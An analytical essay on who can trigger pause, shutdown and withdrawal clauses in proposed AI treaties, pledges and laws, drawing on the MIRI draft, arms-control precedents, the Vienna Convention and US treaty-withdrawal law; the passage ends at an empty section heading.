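# Who may trigger pause, shutdown or exit provisions in AI agreements

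## What pause, shutdown and exit clauses do

Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), which range from draft treaties to company pledges, commit states or companies to limits on how they build and use AI systems. Several include clauses that change the parties' obligations when somebody acts or some event occurs. A *pause* clause temporarily stops the training, study or release of AI systems while the agreement stays in force. A *shutdown* clause switches off a system or facility that is already running. An *exit* clause lets a party withdraw from the agreement and its limits. The act that activates such a clause is its *trigger*, and the state, developer, official or body entitled to perform that act is the *trigger holder*.

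The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an international technical body the power to monitor medium-sized training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) and to order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The run continues once the body deems it safe. The draft also requires a shutdown if the body cannot establish what a data centre's AI chips are doing. The operator must then switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has an exit clause that lets any state withdraw by giving six months' notice that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

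An easy trigger makes restraint more likely in a pause clause but less likely in an exit clause. If the technical body can stop a training run alone, immediately and on modest evidence, more runs will stop than if it needed a unanimous vote or proof of harm. If withdrawal is just as easy, a state can leave as soon as the limits start to hurt its interests. Someone who wants AI development to go slowly should therefore want a pause that is easy to trigger and an exit that is hard to trigger.

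But states choose whether to sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects them to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke also thinks a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to break it. An exit clause that no state can use may therefore lead to fewer members or more cheating. Similarly, a body that triggers pauses on weak evidence will raise false alarms, and a state that expects many of them may never join. The simple rule therefore holds for an agreement already in force, with a fixed membership.

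How easily a clause can be triggered depends on who may invoke it, what evidence they need, how soon it takes effect, and who may cancel or reverse it. The table compares the clauses above on these points, along with one more from Scher and colleagues, which covers training runs larger than their draft allows.

| Clause | Who may start it | On what evidence | How soon it takes effect | Who may cancel or reverse it |
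|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of a training run (Scher and colleagues) | The technical body | Worrying signs during monitoring | At once | The technical body; the US or China may also veto the order |
| Halt of an oversized run (Scher and colleagues) | The state that discovers it | The size of the run | On discovery | Only the technical body may let the run resume |
| Switching off AI chips (Scher and colleagues) | The technical body | Its judgement that it cannot verify their use | At once | The technical body, which decides what verification is sufficient |
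| Withdrawal (Miotti) | Any state | The state's own account of extraordinary events | Six months after notice | No other party has a power to refuse |

A clause can be easy to use in one respect and hard in another. Under Miotti's exit clause, a state can choose to leave and judge its own reasons for doing so, but the process is slow. States must also be able to act once a clause is triggered. Miotti therefore requires them to show that they can quickly stop a training run or cut off access to a model, and to test their emergency plans regularly.

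### Discretionary and automatic triggers

A trigger is *discretionary* if its holder judges whether to act. It is *automatic* if a stated fact, such as a failed safety test or a training run above a set size, leads to the consequence without any further decision. The technical body's pause order is discretionary. The halt of an oversized run is automatic, at least on paper, because the state that finds one must report it and stop it. The rule on chips is mixed. The body judges whether verification works, but if it decides that verification doesn't work, the chips are automatically shut off.

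Proposals for national law also mix automatic and discretionary powers. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for US legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would give the government discretion to block models it deems unsafe. It also contains a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. The wait would apply automatically to every such model, dangerous or not. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, an article in Chinese, adds that regulators could lengthen the wait considerably at their discretion.

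An automatic trigger is attractive because nobody has to take an unpopular decision under pressure. A company with billions invested will also find a numerical threshold harder to dispute than an official's judgement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) accordingly calls for a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide regime to prevent training runs that use more than a critical amount of computation, or *compute*.

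Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit could after two years produce a model that would once have needed nine times as much compute. To address this, Miotti proposed reviewing the limits every year. Scher and colleagues go further and also restrict research into better methods.

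A threshold also gives companies an incentive to game it. Finke argues that firms with money at stake would work to meet the conditions for relaxing an agreement regardless of their purpose, and that the conditions that are easiest to check tend to be poorer measures of the real risk. I see no reason to expect conditions that start a pause to be different.

 

The problem is less severe if crossing a compute threshold triggers an inquiry and people then decide whether to order a stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 proposal for a conditional treaty, treats compute as an "initial filter". Under the proposal, a model above the threshold must undergo tests and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, some of them run by public bodies with inside access, and its developer must pass security and governance audits.

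### Treaties, pledges, contracts and laws

Pause, shutdown and exit clauses can appear in a treaty between states, a pledge among developers, a commercial contract or a domestic law. A contract might let a supplier suspend a customer's access to a model, or let either side terminate on notice. The form of the agreement determines who must comply when a clause is triggered. A treaty binds states, but most large AI projects belong to companies, so a pause order under a treaty stops a company's training run only if national law requires the company to obey. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States implemented through a 1998 act and Commerce Department regulations.

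Pledges apply directly to the companies, but there is little to enforce them. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on November 30 that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and called on its rivals to make the same commitment. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards. Competition authorities might also treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be lawful.

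### The most detailed draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft in November 2025. It is meant to prevent *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. MIRI says in its *Summary* of the fifteen articles that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Readers who think the risk is much lower will find the sacrifices the draft requires hard to accept, but its institutions are still worth knowing because few other proposals specify who would do what.

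An Executive Council sits at the top, beginning with the United States and China, and may admit others. It sets policy and the budget, approves inspections at short notice, and acts only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks AI chips, checks their use and proposes changes to the technical rules. The council appoints and can recall the body's head, the Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once, and has short-lived emergency powers. Each council member may veto the technical body's decisions. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice.

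The limits on training use a count of *floating-point operations*, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total over a training run measures the run's size. The draft sorts runs as follows:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total. Inspectors must approve it, and the technical body may monitor it.
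- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits the run, apart from exceptions that the technical body may authorise for uses it considers safe.

For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ceiling is lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second under favourable but realistic conditions. At that rate they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's ceiling. The draft therefore imposes a standing pause on frontier training, which nobody has to trigger. Its pause orders apply to the smaller runs it still permits.

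Miotti also set a ceiling of 10^24, but counted operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. Two agreements with the same figure can therefore set different limits unless they define the count in the same way.

These limits would mean little without *verification*, the checks each party uses to confirm that the others comply. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so the draft focuses on monitoring them. Within 120 days, states would gather every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities, where inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor them. The technical body could also measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declarations.

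Most of the draft's triggers depend on evidence from verification, which is easier to get for large chip clusters than for small ones. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. They call their numerical limits best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

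### The position in December 2026

The United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, have no binding agreement that provides for a pause. At their September summit they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but President Trump said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when negotiations would happen or how the rules would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more concrete result, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).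 That rule covers the use of AI in war and does not restrict training.

Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of development. He proposes an international standards body instead, in an essay for *Foreign Affairs* whose Greek version is titled *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026). According to a Bulgarian report on the essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, states would write the body's safety standards into their own laws. The body would certify the states that comply and encourage trade in AI technology only among them. The model is the Financial Action Task Force, whose grey and black lists lead banks to drop business with countries that are lax on money laundering. The standards body would have no power to order a pause, but would put pressure on governments through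 trade.

In October, more than two dozen researchers suggested enforcing a pause through hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the researchers, describes a pause of perhaps ten years. Because the limit would be built into the chips, the pause would depend less on anyone later deciding to trigger it.

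Within the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, while Amodei rejects a full pause and wants a legal speed limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be about twice as long if they could not follow American work. If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, and the United States would lose less of its lead by regulating alone than many people assume. American laws might therefore not have to wait for a treaty. Amodei's outline gives the trigger to a government authority with power to block a model. OpenAI's proposal of the same day leaves open both the government's role and the consequences for a company that breaks the rules.

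## Withdrawal by a single state

Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft both let a state decide on its own to leave, and they take the wording of their exit clauses from arms control. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons contain nearly the same sentence about extraordinary events and supreme interests. Governments have rarely invoked this clause, but the few cases show that it gives the departing state a lot of freedom and that the other parties can do little in response.

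### The supreme-interests clause

Article X of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons, is typical. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the website of the UN's disarmament office, gives these steps:

1. The state decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its country's supreme interests.
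2. It gives three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council.
3. It states in the notice which events it has in mind.
4. When the three months end, the treaty no longer binds it.

The state can take all of these steps without anyone else's agreement. The right to withdraw arises if the state "decides" that the events have occurred, so the state itself judges whether they have. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, and a government that left a nuclear treaty over fishing rights would plainly not meet this requirement. But the article names no court or committee that could rule on whether a withdrawal meets it.

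The Security Council receives the notice, but the treaty gives the Council no power to refuse it. The Council can still use its general powers under the UN Charter to demand that the state reconsider or to impose sanctions. Any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution to do either, so the Council could do little if one of those two countries left an AI treaty.

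Exit clauses differ in what they ask of the departing state:

| Agreement | What the state must decide | Must it give reasons? | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | Yes | Three months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | The same | Yes | Six months |
| Treaty on Open Skies (1992) | Only that it wants to leave | No | Six months |
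| Landmine convention (1997) | Only that it wants to leave | Yes, in full | Six months, or longer if the state is then at war |
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | Only that it wants to leave | No | One year |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | No | Twelve months |

The MIRI draft keeps the test but drops the statement of reasons. That looks like a mistake, because the statement gives the other parties specific reasons to dispute.

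In other respects, Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder than the older treaties do. During the twelve months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it remains exposed to the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks on AI projects to military strikes on hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond those they readily found in past withdrawal clauses.

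A state that leaves because it wants to build superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips, so the conditions are least effective against the kind of state they are meant for. They also make the right to leave less valuable to a government deciding whether to join, since leaving wouldn't restore its freedom to develop AI. As one remedy, Scher and colleagues mention having American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's clusters that would let either side shut the clusters down permanently.

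### Leaving without a clause

If a treaty has no exit clause, general rules apply, most of which are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. China joined in 1997.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal in line with the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, Article 56 allows a state to withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators who want an AI treaty to be hard to leave could therefore omit a withdrawal clause, but expressly prohibiting withdrawal would be safer, because a government could otherwise argue that the right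 was implied. Under Article 44, a withdrawal normally covers the whole treaty, so a state could not abandon the limit on training runs and keep its right to inspect other countries' data centres.

Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for withdrawal. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke suggests that a change might meet this test if it gave a country outside an AI treaty a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

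I doubt that this would work. Anyone who negotiates an AI treaty will have thought about outsiders catching up, and Finke proposes a withdrawal clause for that case. The International Court of Justice took a strict view of the rule in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube. Hungary had relied partly on advances in environmental knowledge. The court did not accept that these were completely unforeseen, and it noted that articles in the treaty allowed the parties to take them into account. An AI treaty with regular reviews of its technical limits would have similar articles.

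A state that relies on Article 62 must also follow the procedure in Article 65. It must tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if no party objects. If one does, the parties must seek a peaceful solution, and after twelve months without one, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. The two sides have 60 days to appoint four conciliators, who have another 60 days to choose a chair, and the commission then has a year to report. The process could last about 28 months from the objection, and the report is not binding. China has opted out of conciliation through a reservation to Article 66.

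As worded, Article 65 applies to a state that invokes a ground in the Vienna Convention itself. A state that uses a treaty's own exit clause only has to send the other parties a written instrument. A supreme-interests clause therefore lets a state leave without going through the formal stage at which the others could object.

Under Article 70, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the agreement, but its exit does not affect obligations and legal situations that arose before it left. A state that secretly carried out a prohibited training run while still a member would remain responsible for that breach.

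### Who acts for the state

Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister may sign an exit notice, and anyone else who signs may have to prove their authority. The state may revoke the notice at any time before it takes effect. Domestic law determines whether the signer needs permission, so who actually controls withdrawal differs from country to country.

The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for a president to make a treaty, but has no provision for leaving one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), Congress and the president usually shared the decision to leave in the nineteenth century. Presidents began to end treaties alone around 1900, and this became normal over the following decades.

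The Supreme Court left the matter unsettled in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had decided to end a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial court ruled for them, but an appeals court ruled for Carter. The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, unsuitable for judges. Justice Powell voted to dismiss because Congress had not formally opposed the withdrawal. If it had, he wrote, the court would have had a duty to resolve the issue.

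Congress tried a modest restriction forty years later. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. On May 22, 2020, the secretaries of state and defence informed Congress that the United States was leaving and would give notice immediately. They had legal advice that the waiting period was unconstitutional. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, gives the reasoning. It treats the decision to use a treaty's exit clause as part of the president's exclusive power to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy.

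The 120 days mattered because a new president took office in January 2021. The treaty text published by the Government of Canada requires six months' notice, so the withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020. Had the administration waited 120 days after informing Congress, it could not have given notice until September 19, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. Joe Biden, who was president by then, could have decided whether to revoke the notice. He might have let it stand, since he later declined to rejoin the treaty.

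Members of Congress criticised the withdrawal, but Congress took no formal action. In 2023, however, it restricted withdrawal from NATO, the military alliance under the North Atlantic Treaty. *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* forbids the president to leave unless two-thirds of the senators present approve or Congress passes an act allowing it. The Congressional Research Service believes this is the first statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty. The statute also bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees.

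Nobody has tested the law. President Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). A former Justice Department lawyer, writing in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, expects the department to advise that the president may leave despite the law. Raufoglu (2026) reports in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* that a bipartisan bill from September would make any step towards withdrawal lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

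A court might well side with Congress if it reached the question, since Powell's objection in *Goldwater* would no longer apply. Finding a plaintiff who is entitled to sue is harder. American courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete personal injury, and individual members of Congress usually cannot. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* summarises a July 2026 meeting at which legal experts and congressional staff looked for plaintiffs who could. The candidates included companies with NATO contracts and Americans employed directly by NATO, who would lose their eligibility to work there. Participants also thought that a chamber of Congress could sue in its own name, but Congress had dropped language authorising such a suit from the 2023 law.

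If the United States joined an AI treaty, Congress could attach a similar restriction, preferably with authority to sue. Without one, the president alone would in practice decide whether to leave. Even with one, the president might send the other members a withdrawal notice while American courts were still deciding whether it was lawful. Participants at the Brookings meeting pointed to the World Health Organization, which has maintained that the United States has not validly left because it did not meet American law's requirement to pay its outstanding dues. Under the MIRI draft, exit notices go to the treaty's technical body, which could also have to decide whether a notice is valid and has no rule for doing so.

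China's formal procedure gives the legislature a larger role. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and important agreements, and the president acts on its decision. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires broadly the same steps for leaving an agreement as for making one. But the Standing Committee follows the Communist Party's leadership, so it is unlikely to stop a withdrawal that the leadership wants. The legislature's role is stronger in Britain, where the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval before giving notice to leave the European Union.

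### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea gave notice under Article X on March 12, 1993. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a demand for access to two undeclared sites from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider.

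On June 11, one day before the exit would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal. In negotiations, the United States had offered it assurances against the threat and use of force. North Korea had therefore gained these assurances by invoking the exit clause, without leaving, and it could still threaten to leave later.

North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on January 10, 2003. According to Finke, it cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution as its reasons. It said the withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

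North Korea's argument that it had only suspended its 1993 withdrawal notice is legally weak. Article X doesn't mention suspending a notice, and the Vienna Convention provides only for revoking one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give new notice in 2003 and could not have left before April of that year. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal at all, and the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty.

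The other parties could dispute North Korea's withdrawal, but this did little to stop its weapons programme. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions and a demand that it retract its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left, but concede that they did not make North Korea stop.

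### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side gave up some protection so that the other would have less reason to build more missiles. In one respect, it is a closer parallel to an AI treaty than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is, because it restrained the two leading powers in a technology both could develop further.

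President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on December 13, 2001, and the United States left six months later, on June 13, 2002. In a public statement quoted by Finke, Bush argued that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorist or rogue-state missiles. He cited the changed relationship with Russia since the collapse of the Soviet Union, but did not rely on a Russian breach. Members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal court dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*.

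The government's main complaint was that the treaty prevented it from building something it now wanted. The treaty was meant to do that, yet the government could still use the supreme-interests clause to withdraw. A future government could make a similar complaint about an AI treaty, for instance that the compute limit prevented it from training models to defend against cyberattacks by a country outside the agreement. A supreme-interests clause would not stop it from leaving on that ground.

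### Whether one exit prompts others

Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left their proposed agreement so that it could race for superintelligence, others might follow. Experience with arms control gives some support to this worry, mainly in cases where the first state to leave was one of two rivals.

The day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had not come into force. Russia took longer to respond to the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had offered to reconsider the decision if Russia returned to full compliance, according to the European Leadership Network (2020), but the United States still left. Russia gave notice in June 2021, saying the American departure had upset the balance of interests among the members, according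 to the Organization for World Peace's *Russia to Leave Treaty on Open Skies*. The treaty's exit clause had required a conference of all the parties within 60 days of the American notice to consider its effects, but it gave them no power to stop either departure.

A treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed a similar path. According to a note on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on superintelligence, the United States left in 2019 over Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits. In this case Russia's conduct helped cause the first exit, so the order of departures is a poor guide to responsibility.

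A treaty can keep its other members after one state withdraws. No other member has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most members never wanted nuclear weapons enough to accept the drawbacks of acquiring them, and one small country's exit did not change that.

Five states have left the landmine convention, under which more than 160 states had agreed to give up anti-personnel mines. On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it intended to leave too. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

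All five countries border Russia, which never joined the convention and had used mines extensively in Ukraine. They had a common reason to leave and would probably have considered it even if none of the others had moved. If one exit had mainly caused the next, one would expect exits to spread to countries that faced no such threat, but there was no general rush to leave. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The joint announcement may still have made each departure easier, since no government had to take the criticism alone.

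The landmine case is therefore better evidence that members leave because of outside threats than because other members leave. For AI, this supports Finke's concern about a country outside the treaty catching up. The rivalry cases are more relevant to a treaty that depends on the United States and China. If either left, the other would have little reason to keep limiting its own models, whatever the remaining members did. The treaty might still be legally in force, because under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention a treaty does not end just because it loses members.

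### Does an easy exit help or hurt?

The main argument for exit rights is that states will promise more if they can later withdraw. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer makes this argument in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). Finke cites Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau (2010), who examined 86 international agreements, for a full discussion of how the option to withdraw encourages states to join. An exit right protects a government that signs an AI treaty against the risk that it has misjudged the technology.

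An exit clause can determine whether a state joins a treaty at all, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that the treaty will serve it well, which it values at 10, and a 20% chance that the treaty will turn out badly, which it counts as a loss of 60. If it can never leave, the expected value of joining is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so it stays out. If an exit clause would cut the loss to 15, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so it joins.

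The other states give up some of their AI development in return for this government's restraint, which is worth less to them if it can end whenever the government changes its mind. Some of them may then decide not to join, or may keep chips and research teams ready in case the treaty collapses. Helfer also recognises that an easy exit encourages states to leave when compliance becomes inconvenient. A government can even benefit from threatening to leave without doing so, as North Korea did in 1993.

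An exit clause also gives states a lawful alternative to cheating. Finke expects states to obey an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations, since the members would have few material ways to punish a great power. Withdrawing lawfully probably damages a state's reputation less than violating the treaty does. That makes leaving easier, but the other members would much rather receive a notice than discover a hidden data centre, provided they have time to respond.

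It is hard to tell from past treaties which effect is larger, because nearly all modern arms control treaties have an exit clause and there are few without one for comparison. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has such a clause and about 190 members, and has lost at most one, but this is weak evidence of how a similar clause would fare in a treaty that restrained the leading powers. The United States left the ABM Treaty under its exit clause once it wanted the defences that the treaty prohibited.

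The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a rare example of a treaty that locked its parties in. It limited the warships of the five main naval powers and allowed none of them to withdraw before the end of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later. Finke considers it relatively successful, though some parties had by then violated its spirit or its terms. Partly because of that success, Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no country outside an AI treaty could realistically develop frontier AI.

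The best reason to let a state withdraw from an AI agreement is that countries outside it may catch up while the members hold back. It seems right to make withdrawal depend on that danger. If the United States and China were both members and controlled the supply of advanced chips, the danger would be small, and an unconditional right to withdraw would mainly help whichever of them first regretted signing. But if several capable countries stayed outside, a treaty with no exit would expose its members to a risk they could not control, and few governments would sign it.

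## Notice periods and who gains from the delay

A state that gives notice under an AI treaty must keep obeying it until the notice period ends. In the meantime, the other members can respond and the departing state can prepare. The right length depends on whether the drafters worry more about a member leaving in order to race or about an outsider racing while the members cannot yet leave. The MIRI draft is mainly a defence against racing members and calls for twelve months' notice, while Finke is concerned with outsiders and proposes four.

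### Twelve months or four

Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. Suppose a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so with a notice period of about that length, a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training at about the time the data centre was ready.

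Finke also mentions that the fastest schedule planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, which would give the same notice period as the MIRI draft. Four months is safer for members who fear an outsider, because it allows for one that builds as fast as anyone yet has. A longer period would do if members could reliably prevent or predict the outsider's growth in computing power. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined.

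Scher and colleagues chose a twelve-month notice period for withdrawal from their MIRI draft agreement to benefit the members that stay. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a notice period of only 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year, but neither requires a departing state to dismantle anything. Under the MIRI draft, the year allows time to remove or disable the state's large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A cooperative state could probably manage that, since the draft allows only 120 days to gather all clusters at the outset.

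The two proposals would not work well together. A state that withdraws under Finke's proposal needs its chips, because it is leaving to stay ahead of a rival outside the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, it would have no chips by the end of its notice period, and the rival would overtake it anyway.

Whether Finke's outsider is likely to appear depends on the chip trade. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to need perhaps a couple of years to catch up with a paused United States and China. On those assumptions, the members would have advance warning of an outsider, and Finke would leave out the exit clause. The four-month period suits a looser treaty that limits training but does little to control who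 buys chips.

### How much warning an exit gives

Suppose a member leaves in order to train a model far above the treaty's limits. The time the others have, counted from the day of the notice, is roughly:

warning = notice period + rebuilding time + training time − hidden head start

Training time is the easiest part to estimate. An H100 chip can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would then perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling, would take about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same cluster would reach the ceiling in seven hours.

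The table applies the formula to this run, assuming no hidden head start. It uses Finke's two construction times for rebuilding, and an estimate from Scher and colleagues for a state that has also lost its chip industry.

| What happens to the chips | Notice | Rebuilding | Training | Total warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay, Finke's notice period | 4 months | None | 1 month | 5 months |
| They stay, MIRI's notice period | 12 months | None | 1 month | 13 months |
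| They go, but the state can buy more | 12 months | 4 to 12 months | 1 month | 17 to 25 months |
| They go, and the state must build its own chip industry | 12 months | A decade or more | 1 month | 11 years or more |

If the chips stay in place, the notice period provides twelve of the thirteen months' warning under the MIRI draft and four of the five under Finke's. The other parties then have about a month before the training run is complete, or 12 days if it uses the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume in their own calculations.

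A larger run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost ten months on the same cluster, longer than Finke's whole notice period, but a state with a million chips could also finish it in 29 days. One such run is unlikely to be enough for superintelligence, which would probably take many experiments and several generations of models. The departing state would have one large new model after 29 days, but nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

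The gain from removing the chips depends almost entirely on whether the state can replace them. The MIRI draft removes chips and chip-making machines but leaves the buildings and power lines, so a state with a willing supplier might refill the buildings in less than four months. If the remaining members control the supply, replacing the chips would take years of work. Removal therefore has to be combined with export controls. The draft includes such controls, with a presumption against selling AI chips to any state outside the treaty.

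Hidden preparation reduces the warning that a notice period gives. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need eight years for the 10^26 run. A cluster of 10,000 would need under ten months, so a state that switched one on when it gave notice could finish before a twelve-month period ran out. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, but are less sure about 1,000. The notice period therefore gives reliable warning only if inspections can find clusters in the thousands.

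A state can also prepare within the rules by building up a large stock of declared chips for running existing models, then switching them to training once the agreement no longer binds it. The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council cap annual chip production for this reason. *Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, ranks the collapse of the deal as a greater danger than secret projects, and calls for measures set up in advance that would make the chips easier to control if the deal collapsed.

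### Leaders and followers

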